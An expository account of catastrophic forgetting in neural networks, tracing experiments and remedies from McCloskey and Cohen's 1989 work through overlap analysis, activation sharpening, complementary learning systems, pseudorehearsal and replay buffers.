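The network received each syllable together with a context pattern that marked which list was in use, so it had enough information to answer "dax" with "regal" for the first list and "keen" for the second. Yet after only a little training on the second list, it lost almost all of the first, before it had mastered the second. When McCloskey and Cohen asked for a first-list response, the output tended to resemble the second-list one. When they alternated the two lists during training, the same network reached 100% on both.

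Rueckl (1993), in *Jumpnet*, repeated the experiment with a similar network of 20 input, 30 hidden and 10 output units, and found the same rapid loss. The network needed an average of 28 passes to learn the first list and 46.5 to learn the second. Learning the first list thus made the second considerably harder to learn, and the network still forgot the first.

McLaren's analysis suggests why the context pattern failed to protect the first list. While the network is learning that list, the same context accompanies every pair, so the syllable "dax" is enough to identify "regal", and nothing in the training makes the answer depend on the context. Once "dax" has to produce "keen", training suppresses "regal" as a response to "dax", and the network has no other way to recover it. In McLaren's own simulation, with two pairs per list, alternating the lists led to weights that produced an adjective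 only when the syllable and the right context appeared together. Such weights can hold both lists, but training on only one list does not push the network towards them.

### Changes that did not help

To try to fix the problem, McCloskey and Cohen changed the number of hidden units and the learning rate, trained the network on the first list for longer than necessary, and froze some of the weights before training it on the second list. They also changed the output units' target values from the usual 0.1 and 0.9 to 0 and 1. None of these changes reduced the forgetting satisfactorily.

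The two-weight network helps explain most of these failures. With a lower learning rate it takes more steps, but w₁ still ends at 3 and the old answer is still 4 instead of 2. Rueckl makes the general point that smaller steps reduce interference only by also slowing the new learning.

Extra training on the old item does nothing in the two-weight network, because the old answer is already exact and the gradient is zero. In McCloskey and Cohen's network, extra training could still change the weights a little, since the outputs could always get slightly closer to their targets. Targets of 0 and 1 push the weights further, because its units can approach those values but never reach them. Later training then has more to undo, but nothing prevents it from doing so.

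Freezing weights fails in the two-weight network for a different reason. Only w₁ affects the new answer, so freezing w₂ protects nothing, and freezing w₁ makes the new item impossible to learn. Freezing might work better in a network with thousands of weights, but it would require some way to tell which weights matter to the old items.

Hetherington and Seidenberg tried 13, 25 and 50 hidden units in their copy of the addition network and got essentially the same results each time. Extra units should have helped if the network had lacked capacity, so this result fits the evidence from mixed training.

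### Ratcliff's tests of recognition

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, independently reached a similar conclusion using a different kind of memory. In a recognition test, people study a series of items and then have to tell them from new ones. Ratcliff modelled this with encoder networks, which learn to reproduce each input pattern at the output after passing it through a hidden layer. If a network reproduces studied patterns more accurately than new ones, the accuracy of the copy can serve as a measure of familiarity.

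Ratcliff had the networks study items in sequence, as people do in memory experiments. Both small and large networks rapidly forgot items they had learned well, and a single learning trial on a new item was enough to cause a substantial loss. The output for an old item was often a blend of that item and the new one. Items studied in groups were retained better than items studied singly, which makes sense because training mixes the members of a group with one another. But the loss was still large, and adding hidden units did not reduce it.

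Ratcliff's networks also failed in a way that the addition experiment did not show. The more people study a set of items, the better they distinguish them from new ones. In the networks, this ability either declined with further learning or rose and fell irregularly.

This can happen when an encoder gets too good at copying. In the extreme case, its weights pass every value through unchanged, so it reproduces any pattern perfectly, including those it has never seen. The quality of the copy then can't be used to tell old items from new ones. Hopfield's overloaded network had the opposite problem. It failed at recall but could usually still recognise what it had stored.

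Ratcliff added output units to signal whether an item was old or new, but they became active for every input. Adding a context pattern did not help either. Mixed training may not solve this second problem. A network trained on a large and varied enough set may stop forgetting because it has learned to copy any input, and then it cannot recognise which inputs it has seen before.

### How much was really lost

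Hetherington and Seidenberg replied to McCloskey and Cohen in the same year. They reproduced and accepted the basic result, using 16 addition facts involving one and 16 involving two, with no fact in both sets. The number of ones facts the network got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five. But they doubted that the network had really unlearned the facts it now got wrong.

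A network can get every answer wrong while its weights remain close to ones that would get them right, and counting correct answers does not detect this. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied his own memory in the 1880s, used a more sensitive test. He measured how much faster he relearned forgotten material than he had first learned it. Psychologists call the difference savings. If a list takes 20 passes to learn and 4 to relearn, the savings are 80%.

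Hetherington and Seidenberg trained the network on the ones for 40 passes, then on the twos for 40. Afterwards it got 12.5% of the ones right. They then trained it on the ones mixed with a set of threes, which it had never seen. If training on the twos had erased all trace of the ones, the network should have learned both sets at the same speed.

After three passes, the network got 86.3% of the ones right, and after five passes 97.5%. Over those five passes it did about equally well on the threes. A network that already knows some addition seems to pick up further addition facts quickly, so the recovery is weak evidence that it had retained the ones. Over the first 25 passes taken together, however, the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. Hetherington and Seidenberg found no difference in difficulty between the two sets when they trained fresh networks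 on both from the start, so the savings were real, but smaller than the recovery figures alone suggest.

Another experiment used a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 written words. Twenty training trials on "pint" made its pronunciation of "tint" worse, as one would expect for words that look alike but sound different. Two trials on "tint" then brought the error on that word below its original level.

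If so little retraining is enough, strict blocks of training may be what makes the loss catastrophic. Hetherington and Seidenberg pointed out that schools do not teach arithmetic in this way. Children practise old problems alongside new ones, and textbooks tend to order problems by the size of the sum, so that the sets overlap. They designed a schedule that phased new sets in and old ones out:

| Stage | Sets of problems in each pass |
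|---|---|
| 1 | ones twice |
| 2 | ones twice, twos once |
| 3 | ones once, twos twice, threes once |
| 4 | ones once, twos twice, threes twice, fours once |
| 5 | twos once, threes twice, fours twice, fives once |

Each set now had 13 problems. Introducing the twos slightly lowered performance on the ones, but the network soon recovered, and later sets caused smaller drops. The last stage contained no ones, yet after 35 passes through it, or 2,730 problems, the network still got 91% of the ones right. With strict blocks, it had lost most of them after 80 problems.

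The first four stages succeeded because of reminders, which confirms what McCloskey and Cohen had already shown about mixed training. The last stage is harder to explain this way. The earlier mixing may have led to weights that suited addition in general, so learning the fours and fives required little change to them, but Hetherington and Seidenberg did not test this. They cautioned that small simulations of this kind, including their own, could not establish what networks can do in principle.

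### Shallow and deep forgetting

All the speakers at a 1993 workshop used the savings test to measure forgetting, according to the workshop report, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. Using this test could considerably change how much forgetting researchers found. In an expanded version of Ratcliff's first experiment, backpropagation networks retained at least 80% of what they had learned, as measured by the number of passes they needed to relearn it.

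Later work also found some forgetting that networks could not quickly reverse, and researchers came to report both savings and correct answers. Savings show whether some trace of the old learning remains in the weights. For anyone who needs the network to answer now, without access to the old training examples, the test of correct answers is the measure that matters, and a network with 80% savings may still fail it completely.

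Savings also have a weakness as evidence, because measuring them requires retraining the network on the same items. This makes it hard to separate what the network had kept from what it has just been taught. An effect studied by Stone and Jupp in *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) avoids this difficulty. People who relearn some of the words of a forgotten language seem to recover other words they have not practised. Stone and Jupp proved that storing associations as distributed representations necessarily produces this kind of recovery.

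A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose it has learned to answer 2 for the input (1, 1) and 3 for the input (1, 0), with weights of 3 and −1. Later learning changes the weights to 1 and −2, so it now answers −1 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0). Retraining on (1, 0) alone returns the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at −2. The answer for (1, 1) then rises from −1 to 1, which cuts its error from 3 to 1, although the network was not retrained on that input.

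This works because the original weights gave the right answer to both items. Relearning one item moves the weights closer to their original values, which helps the other on average, though not in every case. If the later learning had changed only w₂, the network would still have answered (1, 0) correctly, so retraining on that item would have recovered nothing.

### Why psychologists cared

Mixed training was an adequate solution for an engineer in 1990 who still had all the examples. It was less useful to psychologists, who wanted to know whether networks were a good account of human memory. People almost never forget the whole of an old word list when they learn a new one, and a model that can keep its old knowledge only by going over everything again fails to account for this central fact about human memory.

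The result also weakened the case for models that had seemed successful. A network that reads words aloud like an adult may still be a poor account of how a child learns to read if it was trained on thousands of words together from the start. Psychologists also could not drop the shared weights and keep the rest of the theory, because the networks' ability to generalise depended on those weights.

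Hetherington and Seidenberg's defence, that real learning is less strictly divided than McCloskey and Cohen assumed, works fairly well for school arithmetic but, as they acknowledged, not for Ratcliff's experiments. In a typical recognition experiment, people do see unrelated items one at a time, too quickly to rehearse them much, and they still remember in ways that none of Ratcliff's networks matched. Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that backpropagation in multilayer networks was probably the wrong account of this kind of memory, but left open whether it might suit other kinds.

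The contrast between networks and living learners has exceptions. Researchers trained rats to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. The rats pressed a lever fastest around the time they expected the food, so the timing of their presses showed how well they had adjusted. They took as long to adjust to the second change as to the first, with no sign that their original training helped. The two changes are only loosely comparable, though, since a change from 8 seconds to 40 may simply be harder than the reverse. Rats that had first learned both intervals mixed together could later switch between them quickly. A backpropagation network would probably do much the same in both cases.

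People can show similar interference when they learn movements. Brashers-Krug and colleagues (1995), in *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning*, found that learning a second motor task caused catastrophic interference under some conditions, while under others the subjects seemed immune. They took this as a sign that motor learning can go through consolidation, a process that makes it more resistant to later disturbance. They reproduced the human results with a modular network in which some connections changed quickly and others slowly.

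## Why shared weights overwrite: the overlap account of the 1990s

The experiments of 1989 and 1990 showed that a network could lose old learning abruptly, but not what determines how much it loses. Almost all the early remedies assumed that the loss depends on overlap, the degree to which two items activate the same units. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, called catastrophic forgetting a direct consequence of overlap and predicted that reducing overlap would reduce forgetting. For the simplest networks, a little algebra is enough to derive this relationship.

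### How one training step changes an old answer

Take a single linear unit, whose output is the dot product of its weights and its input. Let the error be the target minus the output, and let training reduce half the square of this error (the half only removes a factor of 2). One gradient step on a new item then changes the weights by

learning rate × new error × new input

The output for an old item is the dot product of the weights and the old input. It therefore changes by

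learning rate × new error × (old input · new input)

where the dot stands for the dot product. The formula contains nothing about how long the network practised the old item. This fits French's observation that a network trained 1,000 times on an association forgets it as quickly as one trained 100 times.

Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5), which give the old input (1, 1) its target of 1. The new input is (1, 0), with a target of 0. The unit outputs 0.5 for it, so the error is −0.5, and the dot product of the two inputs is 1. A full step, with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights to (0, 0.5). The new output is now correct, but the old one has dropped from 1 to 0.5, as the formula predicts. Weights of (0, 1) would satisfy both items, so the loss comes from the order of training. If training alternated between the items, fully correcting the error on each in turn, the remaining error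 would halve every round.

Suppose instead that the new input is (1, −1), with a target of 1. The unit's output is 0, so the error is 1, twice as large as before. But the dot product of the new input with the old input, (1, 1), is zero. A step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights to (1, 0), which gives the correct output for the new input and keeps the output for the old one at 1. Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, states the general rule that inputs at right angles to each other do not interfere in associative learning of this kind.

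Two items can share every unit without interfering if activities can be negative. For example, both units are active in (1, 1) and in (1, −1), but the dot product of the two patterns is zero. If each unit is either 0 or 1, the products can't cancel. Two random patterns over 32 such units, each with half the units active, have an average dot product of 8, compared with zero for units of −1 and 1. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky reported at the 1993 workshop that recoding inputs from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 significantly reduced interference, according to *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. Kortge thought that activities running from 0 to 1 were probably one reason Ratcliff's networks forgot so much.

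The addition facts were a particularly bad case because problems such as 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 shared six of their seven active input units. In a network with no hidden layer, fully correcting the answer to one would shift the answer to the other by six-sevenths as much.

### Networks with hidden layers

In a deeper network, the gradient of the output takes the place of the input. It lists how much the output would change if each weight rose slightly. For the linear unit this list is simply the input. For any other network, a small step on a new item changes the old output by approximately

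learning rate × new error × (old gradient · new gradient)

The result is only approximate because the gradients themselves change as the weights move.

For the weights from the last hidden layer to the output, the gradient is the activity of the hidden units, so interference through these weights depends on how much two items overlap in the hidden layer, however similar or different their inputs are. For weights further back, the dot product of two items' gradients equals the overlap between the activities entering the layer multiplied by the overlap between the signals backpropagated to it. If either overlap is zero, training on one item does not disturb the other through those weights.

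This meant researchers could try to reduce forgetting by changing how the network represented its inputs, even though they usually could not choose the inputs themselves. French concluded that forgetting was worst when high overlap in the hidden layer coincided with a large error at the output, two of the three factors in the formula.

### Activation sharpening

French measured overlap slightly differently, by taking the smaller of the two activities at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. The patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.3. For activities between 0 and 1, this measure is zero exactly when the dot product is zero.

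To lower it, French added a stage to ordinary training that pushes the network towards patterns with a few very active units and many nearly silent ones. For each item, the procedure is as follows:

1. Feed the input forward to the hidden layer and record the activities.
2. Choose the most active units, one or more of them. Move each a fifth of the way towards 1, and move all the other units a fifth of the way towards 0.
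3. Treat the difference between the new activities and the recorded ones as an error, and use backpropagation to adjust the weights between the input and the hidden layer.
4. Run the input through the whole network and take an ordinary backpropagation step.

If the hidden activities are (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and the procedure sharpens only the most active unit, their new targets are (0.16, 0.08, 0.92, 0.08). One pass has little effect, but the changes build up over training. Sharpening also continues after the network has learned the item, so extra practice gives some protection.

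Sharpening works because backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the unit that feeds it. A new item that leaves most hidden units nearly inactive barely alters the weights leading out of them. The new pattern also has to become sharp before it does much damage, so French kept the learning rate low. Preliminary tests suggested that lowering it further reduced forgetting.

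French tested the method on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. The network learned eleven associations and then one more. French then counted how many cycles the network needed to relearn one of the original eleven, and averaged the figures over twenty runs.

| Hidden units sharpened | Cycles to relearn an old association |
|---|---|
| None | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
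| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

With eight units, there are only eight ways to pick a single active unit, too few for eleven associations, but there are 28 ways to pick two. French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that gives more combinations than there are items. Sharpening more units than that increases the average overlap between patterns. Two randomly chosen sets of two units out of eight share 0.5 units on average, while two sets of four share two.

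These relearning times measure savings, not correct answers. The method also failed on large sets of data, because few sharp patterns are available. French then tried a technique that kept hidden patterns distributed but pushed them apart. A separate network learned a prototype for each target. The main network moved a new item's hidden pattern toward its prototype. It also pushed that pattern away from the previous item's pattern, by an amount that depended on how different the two items' targets were. This also reduced forgetting significantly.

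Two existing models supported French's case. One was Sparse Distributed Memory, Pentti Kanerva's design with a million storage locations, which stores each pattern in about 1,000 of them. Two unrelated patterns therefore share about one location, and the memory can hold tens of thousands of patterns before they interfere. As the number approaches 100,000, the memory becomes full, so old patterns start to disappear and it no longer stores new ones properly.

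The other model, John Kruschke's ALCOVE, gives each hidden unit a position in the space of possible inputs. A unit's activity falls exponentially with its distance from the current input, so only nearby units respond. Learning about one region therefore hardly changes the weights used for another. Widening the range over which each unit responds brings the interference back.

### Learning only from what is new

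Kortge changed the learning rule and kept the representations the same. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest, but half of all possible directions also lower it, only more slowly. A learning rule can therefore use a slower direction that does less damage to earlier learning.

Like Ratcliff, Kortge used encoder networks, which copy familiar patterns accurately. For an unfamiliar pattern, the input minus the output roughly shows what is new in it. Kortge called this difference the novelty vector. The learning rule uses this vector instead of the unit activities to calculate the weight changes. For the hidden layer, it feeds the novelty vector through the first set of weights and uses the result.

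The two-weight example shows why this helps. Suppose a linear encoder has been trained only on the pattern (1, 1). Given (1, 0), it reproduces the part along (1, 1), which is (0.5, 0.5). The novelty vector is the remainder, (0.5, −0.5), which is at right angles to (1, 1). If the unit with weights (0.5, 0.5) now learns the new item by moving along this vector, its output for (1, 1) cannot change. With a learning rate of 2, one step takes the weights to (0, 1), which give the correct output for both items. With a learning rate of 1, one step moves the new output only halfway to its target, which is the slower learning that Kortge accepted.

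Kortge trained networks of 32 input, 16 hidden and 32 output units on 15 patterns, one after another. With random patterns, the novelty rule forgot less than standard backpropagation, but backpropagation also improved greatly in larger networks. Larger starting weights helped backpropagation too, because they push units towards the extremes of their range, where further training barely changes them.

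The difference was much clearer when all the patterns were distorted copies of one prototype, in which each element had a one-in-four chance of being flipped. Networks trained with standard backpropagation forgot heavily, and larger ones did no better. The novelty rule showed very little interference. The formula may explain why size made no difference. For random patterns, the overlap shrinks relative to the patterns' length as units are added, but for these distorted copies it stays at about a quarter.

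The rule compares the input with the output, so it does not carry over directly to networks whose outputs look nothing like their inputs. Kortge called the definitions of novelty heuristics and admitted that the one for the hidden layer had little justification. In small networks trained heavily on each pattern, the rule also seemed to store less than backpropagation.

### The price in generalisation

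The spillover that causes interference also lets a network generalise, as the example of the apes and the onions showed. Kortge called these effects two sides of the same coin, and the same formula describes both.

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) describes a network that shows how overlap can help. David Rumelhart had trained it on simple facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly, and it learned similar hidden patterns for similar creatures. When its trainers then taught it only that a sparrow is a bird, it gave the sparrow a pattern close to those of the robin and the canary. As a result, it also produced every other property that those two birds share when tested on the sparrow.

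It is less clear how much generalisation a network loses when overlap falls. McClelland and colleagues cite French for the view that the loss is dramatic. French had argued more cautiously that sharpening would probably reduce generalisation somewhat, because it forces information through a bottleneck, and left the size of the loss to further study.

The simulations in Lewandowsky's *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* suggest that whether reducing interference harms generalisation depends on the method. Activation sharpening reduced interference without harming generalisation, but methods that narrowed the range of inputs to which each hidden unit responds did harm it. This makes sense because a sharpened network still has units that respond to broad regions of the input space, and its weights still determine how it treats an unfamiliar input. If every unit responds only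 to inputs very close to its own position, an input that falls between those positions activates almost nothing, and the network behaves more like a lookup table.

### Networks that already know the domain

McCloskey and Cohen's networks started from random weights, whereas people who learn a new fact already know a great deal. In *Catastrophic Interference Is Eliminated in Pretrained Networks* (1993), Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington first trained networks on a random sample of items from a structured domain, then taught them new items in sequence, and found that the new items no longer caused interference.

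Under the formula, this can happen in two ways, and researchers proposed both. First, the error can be smaller. If a domain is regular, a network can learn its regularities from a large sample, so it already answers a new item nearly correctly and has little to change. Second, the patterns can overlap less. Hetherington told the workshop that earlier knowledge led the network to encode new items with more orthogonal patterns (closer to right angles) than an untrained network would. Like the other workshop speakers, however, Hetherington measured forgetting by savings.

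Both explanations require old items to carry information about new ones. Spelling and pronunciation meet this condition fairly well, since words that look alike usually sound alike. The word pairs in Barnes and Underwood's experiment have no such regularity for a network to learn in pretraining, so practice with other syllables does not help anyone guess that "dax" goes with "regal".

Exceptions can cause interference even in a regular domain. McClelland and colleagues took a network already trained on plants and animals and repeatedly taught it only that penguins are birds that can swim but cannot fly. It began to give the same answers for all animals and, to a lesser extent, for plants. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish also swim and do not fly, but its answers about other birds became much worse. The penguin was so disruptive because it produced a large error and overlapped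 heavily with what the network had already learned. The damage was somewhat milder than in McCloskey and Cohen's network.

Much larger models show a similar benefit from pretraining. *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2022) found that large pretrained image and language models resisted forgetting significantly better than models trained from scratch. The advantage grew with the size of both the model and the pretraining data.

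### Why half-similar tasks can do the most harm

The damage to old learning depends on the product of the overlap between the tasks and the error on the new one. As tasks become more alike, the overlap rises but the error may fall, so more overlap doesn't always mean more loss. Learning the same task twice, for example, does no damage because there is no error to correct the second time.

Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) worked this out exactly for linear models in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*. Their model learns one task, then a second with the same answers but with a fraction α of the input dimensions randomly rotated. The tasks are identical at α = 0, and the rotation affects all input dimensions at α = 1.

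The simplest case has one item per task, with inputs of length 1 and a very large number of dimensions. The dot product of the old and new inputs is then about 1 − α. A model that started with all its weights at zero and learned the old answer y gives (1 − α)y for the new input, which is αy too low. Training until the new answer is correct shifts the old one by the error times the overlap:

αy × (1 − α)

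This is zero for identical tasks and for completely scrambled ones. It is greatest at α = 0.5, where the old answer is off by a quarter of y. The squared error is then 0.0625y², which matches the general formula that Goldfarb and colleagues derived for models with many spare dimensions.

An earlier paper, *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022), measured the similarity of two tasks by the angle between them and found that forgetting was worst at 45 degrees. It also showed that forgetting can become arbitrarily severe over some sequences of tasks, but not when the same tasks repeat in a cycle, which is a coarse form of interleaving.

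Forgetting peaks at intermediate task similarity only when the model has far more dimensions than each task constrains. If one task constrains every dimension, learning the next one resets every weight, and forgetting grows with dissimilarity. No weights would fit both tasks in that case, so the model forgets because it lacks capacity. But dissimilar tasks can still cause the most forgetting when some weights would fit both. By the formula of Goldfarb and colleagues, half-similar tasks cause more forgetting than completely scrambled ones only if each task constrains less than about a twentieth of the dimensions.

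Scrambling an input removes its overlap with the original only in a high-dimensional space. In two dimensions, a randomly rotated input is on average about 45 degrees from the original, while in thousands of dimensions it is almost certain to be close to 90. "Dissimilar" tasks therefore still overlap a good deal in a model with few dimensions.

Goldfarb and colleagues checked this on networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, then the same digits with a central square of pixels shuffled. With 400 units in each hidden layer, forgetting was worst when the shuffled square was 16 to 24 pixels wide in a 28-by-28 image, or roughly a third to three-quarters of the pixels. With 20 units per layer, the peak was less pronounced, and fully shuffled images caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones.

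Linear models cannot show what happens when a network's representations change as it learns. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) studied this in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* by training a small "student" network to imitate one "teacher" network and then another. Each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, enough to represent both teachers. The student used the same hidden units throughout but separate output weights for each teacher.

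Forgetting was greatest when the teachers' hidden units were moderately similar, as Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues had found in deep image classifiers in 2020. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student can easily devote one unit to each teacher when the teachers are very different, but that partly similar teachers are harder to separate. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) develops this explanation into a trade-off between reusing a unit and activating a new one. It also reports that interleaving, usually the safest way to train, can do worse at intermediate similarity than methods that hold old weights in place.

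The networks that Holton and colleagues trained on plant positions behaved similarly. They lost the old rule after a 30-degree change but not after a 180-degree change.

Lee and colleagues also separated similarity in features from similarity in output weights, which a single measure of overlap combines. Telling odd digits from even ones and telling small digits from large ones can use the same features with different output weights. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but can use the same output weights. In larger student networks, with 250 hidden units, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of one kind of similarity when the other was held fixed. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two kinds were about equal.

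Which tasks interfered least also depended on when forgetting was measured. Peak forgetting was smallest when the two tasks had unrelated features and identical output weights. In the long run, identical tasks caused the least forgetting, although the student forgot quickly at first and then recovered. This early forgetting presumably occurred because the untrained output weights for the second task produced large errors, which disturbed hidden units that were already correct.

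Not every experiment finds a peak. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a network learned a set of classes, then four other tasks, then a final task that shared some of the original classes. The fewer classes the two tasks shared, the more the network forgot. It forgot less when similar tasks came close together in the sequence. But similarity here means shared classes, so the network was probably practising part of the old task while it learned the new one.

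## Replay, two memory systems and protected weights, 1995 to 2017

Reducing the overlap between items' representations in a network reduces interference, but it can reduce generalisation too. Researchers therefore looked for ways to protect old learning while keeping the overlap. One is replay, or rehearsal, which mixes old items into the new training so that the training error still includes them. Another is to make the weights that matter most to the old items harder to change.

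### Teaching a network about penguins

McClelland and colleagues taught a trained network about penguins in two ways, using the same learning rate for both. In focused learning, they trained it repeatedly on the facts that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly, which damaged much of its knowledge of other animals. In interleaved learning, they started from the same trained network and added the penguin to the full set of facts about plants and animals.

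To measure the damage, they tested the 15 older cases involving the word "can", such as what a robin can do. For each case they added up the differences between the correct and actual values of the output units, then averaged the totals.

The network learned about the penguin much faster with focused learning. Interleaving was slower because most of the training steps went to other items and because the network learned less from each presentation of the penguin. But focused learning did far more damage to the network's knowledge of the older facts. With interleaving, the network eventually gave the right answers for penguins and never showed more than slight interference.

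Under both methods, each training step on the penguin disturbed what the network had learned about the robin. With interleaving, the next step on the robin could correct the disturbance, so the changes that lasted over many rounds were those that worked for both birds.

### A fast store and a slow learner

Interleaving is too slow for much of what people need to learn. Someone who parks on an unfamiliar street has to remember the place after seeing it once. McClelland and colleagues argued that the brain copes by using two memory systems, a theory now called complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, deep inside the brain, stores a new experience quickly. It then reactivates that experience many times, mixed with others, in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Each reactivation changes the connections in the neocortex only slightly.

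Much of the evidence came from amnesia. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a patient known as HM who had lost much of the hippocampal system to surgery. HM had profound difficulty remembering new events and had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but more remote memories seemed intact. In some severe cases of this kind, the loss reaches back 15 years or more.

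In two experiments, rats whose hippocampal system was damaged within a day of learning performed at chance, while rats with later damage did much better. The memory outside the hippocampus must have grown stronger before the later damage. A simpler explanation, that the brain makes two copies of each memory and the hippocampal copy fades sooner, doesn't fit this result, because delaying the damage could then never improve recall.

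Recordings from rats also showed that hippocampal cells that had been active together while an animal explored were active together again when it rested or slept. The neocortex could learn from this replay, though McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that they had little direct evidence that the hippocampus reinstates patterns in the neocortex.

The theory also explains why old memories tend to lose their details. Hippocampal traces decay while the neocortex is still learning from them. The neocortex quickly learns what an event shares with many others, but details peculiar to the event need more repetitions and may be lost before the neocortex learns them.

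Researchers have since amended the theory. According to *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* (2021), the neocortex can quickly absorb a new memory if it fits what a person already knows. The overlap formula would lead us to expect this, because an item that fits produces a small error, whereas the penguin produced a large one. Rival theories hold that some memories always depend on the hippocampus.

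Brain scans of adults give some support to the division of labour. In *Direct neural evidence for the contrastive roles of the complementary learning systems* (2021), people learned unfamiliar words in their own language. Recalling these words activated both the hippocampus and the areas that handle established vocabulary. People who named the items faster relied more on the language areas and less on the areas for memories of events. These correlations fit the theory but don't show that one system trained the other.

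### Why finding structure takes slow learning

McClelland and colleagues gave two reasons why a system that looks for general patterns has to learn slowly. The first is that any single experience is an unreliable sample of the world. Suppose a weight has to settle at the average of some quantity that varies from one experience to the next, and moves a fraction ε of the way towards each new value:

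new weight = old weight + ε × (new value − old weight)

If the learning rate ε is 1, the weight reflects only the latest experience. At ε = 0.1, the weight eventually becomes as accurate as a plain average of 19 experiences, and at ε = 0.01, as accurate as an average of 199. But at ε = 0.01, each experience moves the weight only 1% of the way towards the value for that experience. A learner slow enough to be accurate about birds in general therefore records almost nothing about one particular bird, and needs a second store for individual experiences.

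The second reason applies to gradient training. The gradient for one weight is accurate only if the other weights stay fixed, but training changes them all at once. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of a weight leading into a hidden unit depends on the weights leading out of it. Large simultaneous changes can therefore undo one another and make the weights swing back and forth.

Slow learning alone does not prevent forgetting. French trained a small network to reproduce 12 patterns, then taught it two new pairs chosen to be as disruptive as possible, trying learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.0001. Over 50 runs, the network reproduced no more than 1% of the old patterns exactly. Relearning them took as long as learning them had at first, whereas many earlier experiments had found savings in relearning time. French did not report training the network on all 14 items together, so a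 lack of capacity might have contributed to the forgetting.

French presented this as a problem for McClelland and colleagues because he thought they meant that slow transfer to the neocortex would be enough. They had actually called for slow learning combined with continued exposure to familiar examples. French had still found a gap in their account, because the world does not keep supplying examples of everything a person remembers.

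### Rehearsing made-up items

In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed a way to rehearse without any of the original items. The method, called pseudorehearsal, uses the trained network itself as a source of examples:

1. Feed the network a random input, such as a string of zeros and ones.
2. Record its output. The input and output together form a "pseudopattern".
3. Repeat this to build up a set of pseudopatterns before any new training begins.
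4. Train the network on the new items mixed with this set.

A random input usually looks nothing like an old item, but the network uses the same weights to compute its outputs for both. Enough pairs of random inputs and their outputs therefore roughly describe what the network computes.

Pseudopatterns can protect the old answer in the two-weight network, but not reliably. With both weights at 1, the network correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1), and it now has to answer 3 for (1, 0). If the random input happens to be (1, 1), the pseudopattern is the old item itself, and training reaches weights of 3 and −1, which fit both items. If the random input is (0, 1), the recorded answer is 1, and training on that and the new item leads to weights of 3 and 1, so the answer for (1, 1) still rises to 4. No weights fit the new item and both pseudopatterns together. Too few pseudopatterns may therefore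 fail to protect the old item, while too many can prevent the network from learning the new one. French warned that larger networks may also fail to learn the full set if it contains too many pseudopatterns.

French built the method into a network with two parts, one for learning and one for storage. The learning part trains on a new item as usual, and also on pseudopatterns, which are random inputs paired with the storage part's outputs. Once it has learned both, its weights replace those of the storage part, and the cycle repeats with the next item.

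He tested this on the voting records of 20 members of the US Congress. The network had to identify each member's party from their votes on 16 issues, and it learned the members one at a time. After the last member, about 40% of its answers were within the required margin with ordinary training, compared with 65% with five pseudopatterns for each new member and 85% with 50. Forgetting was also more gradual with pseudopatterns, and errors were largest for the members learned earliest.

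Votes predict party fairly well, so a network can often be right about a member it has forgotten. A test on edible and poisonous mushrooms was harder, because French had chosen the data to cause significant interference. The 20 mushrooms in the second set were near-copies of those in the first, differing in at most three of 22 attributes but belonging to the opposite class. The network had so many inputs that a random input pattern had practically no chance of matching a real mushroom, yet pseudopatterns still improved both exact answers and savings.

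French found that pseudopatterns also made the hidden representations more compact, with activity concentrated in fewer units. His earlier sharpening method had forced networks to form compact representations, but with pseudopatterns they formed without a special rule.

A brain is unlikely to copy a whole set of weights from one part to the other. French showed that pseudopatterns could carry the learning in both directions instead. In 2004, Ans, Rousset and colleagues used this kind of two-way exchange in *Self-refreshing memory in artificial neural networks* and improved the pseudopatterns. They trained each network to reproduce its input as well as give an answer, so they could start with a random input, feed the reproduced version back in, and repeat this several times. The input drifts towards something that reflects what the network has learned, much as a Hopfield network settles into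 a stored pattern.

They also taught networks sequences. Replaying made-up sequences did not protect the old ones, but replaying unordered pseudopatterns from the same network did. Language models can use the same principle by generating their own text to replay.

### Keeping a sample of the real data

If the old data are available, a simpler method is to keep some of them in a replay buffer, which holds a fixed number of items. Reservoir sampling can be used to choose which items to keep when the total number is unknown. A buffer that holds k items takes the first k. After that, the nth item enters with probability k/n and replaces a stored item chosen at random.

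Every item seen so far then has the same probability, k/n, of being in the buffer. Before the nth item arrived, each earlier item was in the buffer with probability k/(n − 1). An item in the buffer is replaced only if the new item enters, with probability k/n, and takes its place, with probability 1/k. It is therefore replaced with probability 1/n and stays with probability (n − 1)/n. Multiplying k/(n − 1) by (n − 1)/n gives k/n.

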